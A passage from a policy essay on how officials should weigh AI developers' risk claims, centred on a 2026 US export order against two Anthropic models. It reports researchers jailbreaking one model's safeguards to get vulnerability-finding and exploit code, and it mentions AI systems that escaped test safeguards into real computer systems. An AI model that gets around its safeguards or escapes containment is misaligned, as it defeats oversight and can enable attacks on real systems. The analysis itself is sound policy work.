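| 67% | Delay; a perfect check is worth 0.33 | Delay; a perfect check is worth 0.33 |
| 27% | Delay; 0.73 | Delay, just; 0.73 |
| 17% | Delay; 0.83 | Allow; 0.50 |

In this example, doubting a warning therefore makes a check more valuable even when the doubt doesn't change the decision. At H = 20 the official delays whether or not the warning is doubtful, but a delay based on a doubtful warning is much more likely to be wasted, and a check can prevent that. If the fees and lost time for a check total 0.4, it is worth doing in every row except 67%.

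Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check catches 80% of high-risk models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. With H at 4 and p at 17%, a clean result lowers the chance of high risk to about 4% and a flag raises it to about 62%. The official should follow the result, and the check is worth about 0.32. With p at 67%, a clean result lowers the chance only to 31%, still above the 25% threshold for delaying. The official would delay either way, so the check has no value for this decision.

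In the high-stakes column, where H is 20, delay is the better choice when the chance that a model is high-risk exceeds 5%. In the earlier example, 10% of all models were high-risk, so an official facing harm on that scale should delay every model by default, with or without a warning. The official then needs to examine the developer's reassurance. If developers of high-risk models seldom report low risk, such a report lowers the chance to about 1%, and the official can allow the release. If most of them would report low risk anyway, the chance falls only to 8.6%, and the official should still delay.

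This assumes that delay prevents the harm completely. If it prevents only half, the official needs twice the probability to justify delaying, which is 50% at H = 4 and 10% at H = 20. If nobody fixes anything during the delay, it may prevent much less than half.

### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models three days after their release. The dispute was about safeguards against hacking, not self-improvement or loss of control, but it shows what can happen when officials believe a developer's warning and doubt its reassurance.

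When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, it wrote that models of this class "present significant risks". The two are the same underlying model, but only Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, was released to the public. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards "robust enough for a general release". Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, detected dangerous requests and passed them to a weaker model. More than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic also said at the launch that no model was likely to resist every narrower jailbreak.

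Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. He then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and stressed that he was worried about the hacking skills of every leading company's models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

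The next afternoon, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

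Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but didn't identify any such use of these models. The restriction was to last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

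The two sides give different accounts of what the government relied on. Anthropic says officials offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, as the place where such assessments happen. He also said the order had not needed a review by other agencies. S&P Global's account of the hearing does not give the evaluation's date or result.

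Officials also had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted the order without being the main reason for it.

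Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the tests that followed. The simplest and most informative was to give the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic asked to write the exploit could do so, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

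On June 26 the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after evaluating what it called "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Diversion means a product reaches people who shouldn't have it. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Most of what is known about these tests comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the problem down. The 99% figure covers only one technique. The comparison with weaker models shows that Amazon's discovery gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it doesn't show what a better jailbreak might let them do. Still, Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had already reproduced the findings with other public models, and CAISI could probably have repeated that comparison in a few days.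 In the terms of the worked example, this was a check that took little effort, on a claim that would have changed the decision.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had paused access or fixed the flaw instead of dismissing it as isolated. This criticism is fair if Anthropic first responded by arguing, because an official with a few hours to decide can't easily tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one.

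An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they didn't pass the bar Mythos had set. The order thus applied to the developer that had warned most loudly about its own model, and its rivals may have concluded that they should warn less. But this is only partial evidence that Anthropic was penalised for its candour, because the UK's AISI had confirmed that Mythos Preview was a capable hacker, and the administration had been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over a Pentagon contract.

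In effect, the department treated Anthropic's classification as a minimum and raised it. It published no threshold and gave no explanation or condition for lifting the restriction, so Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy the department. The legal basis is also uncertain. Harvard Law Review doubts that prompting a model and getting an answer counts as an "export", and a lawsuit filed on June 23 makes the same argument.

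Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it. Officials who rely on such an arrangement will see more models early, but the assessments they get will come from companies trying to avoid another letter.

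### When officials repeat developers' claims

Governments also use developers' statements when arguing in public, where they don't have to explain how much weight those statements deserve. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on September 21, carries the names of 22 presidents, prime ministers and other senior figures, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed when the call appeared, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

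The signatories cite AI systems that got around test safeguards and into real computer systems, and the fear among "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace control. The incidents are well supported, since METR investigated the largest. The executives' warning is an opinion, and some who hold it run companies that the proposed rules would govern. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* notes that the leaders' demand for independent evaluation followed a similar proposal from Dario Amodei.

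The leaders may still be right, but if the 22 signatories are partly repeating what executives told them, their agreement isn't 22 new pieces of evidence. A developer that later cites the statement to support its warning would then partly be citing its own claims.

The leaders also want UN members to explore an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Somebody would have to declare that a threshold had been crossed, and if only the developer can do so, the international plan would rely on self-classification.

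State legislators have used the incidents in a similar way. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) calls the recent reports of agents hacking companies, some of which came from the developers, a "warning shot". Disclosure is supposed to inform legislation, but a nervous company may also notice that its disclosures are used to argue for stricter laws.

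On November 30, British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards recursive self-improvement. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that he based his comments on a letter from AISI. Because AISI has no model to sell, its letter is a better basis for a warning than a company's press release.

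However, the AISI findings that Woollacott reports are about hacking. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone used to double every eight months, and now doubles in under five. This is good evidence that AI's hacking skill is growing rapidly, and a reason to worry about attacks, but it isn't direct evidence that AI systems are close to building their successors without people. An official who wants to repeat Burnham's warning should either add METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic, including its wide range, or limit the claim to hacking.

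### What to record and when to reopen a decision

An official should write down the basis for a decision at the time, including a decision to do nothing. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether new evidence contradicts it. The record should contain:

- the version of the model, its tools and its safeguards, and whether the decision covers internal use;
- each claim that the decision depends on, who made it, and whether anyone outside the company checked it;
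- the assumptions behind the tests, in the way that Barnett and Thiergart propose, with a note of those that nobody has justified;
- what the developer stood to gain if the official believed it;
- a rough estimate of the chance of high risk, the size of the harm and the cost of delay, and how far each would have to move to reverse the decision;
- evidence that the official asked for and didn't get;
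- a date on which the decision lapses unless someone renews it.

The estimate will be crude, but it shows how easily new evidence could reverse the decision. In the worked example, where the cut-off is 25%, an official who delays a release at 27% should expect to reverse that decision on fairly minor new evidence, while one who delays at 67% should not.

A change to the safeguards is a clear reason to look again at an assessment. In September, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, that the model "will allow vulnerability discovery", at least in some cases. Amazon's technique had mostly made Fable 5 find vulnerabilities, and the classifier Anthropic trained in June was meant to stop that. Loosening the safeguard may have been sensible, since weaker models could already find the same flaws. But an official who had cleared Fable 5 because of the June classifier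 would need to know about the change and decide again.

New tools, further training, much heavier internal use, an incident, a much worse result from an outside tester, or a statement to investors that doesn't match the assessment should also reopen a decision. The passage of time alone can be reason enough to reopen one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testing for early signs of danger works only if it happens often enough to catch them before the dangerous ability arrives. If a developer's research has doubled in pace, tests every six months allow as much progress between them as yearly tests used to.

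Restrictions need the same treatment as permissions. Once models from several other companies, or a model anyone can download, can do what a restricted model does, the restriction protects few people and mostly puts one developer at a disadvantage. The official should then lift it or replace it with a rule that covers all models with that capability. An alarming new essay from a chief executive is not enough reason to reopen a decision to permit or restrict a model, unless it contains a fact the official didn't have.
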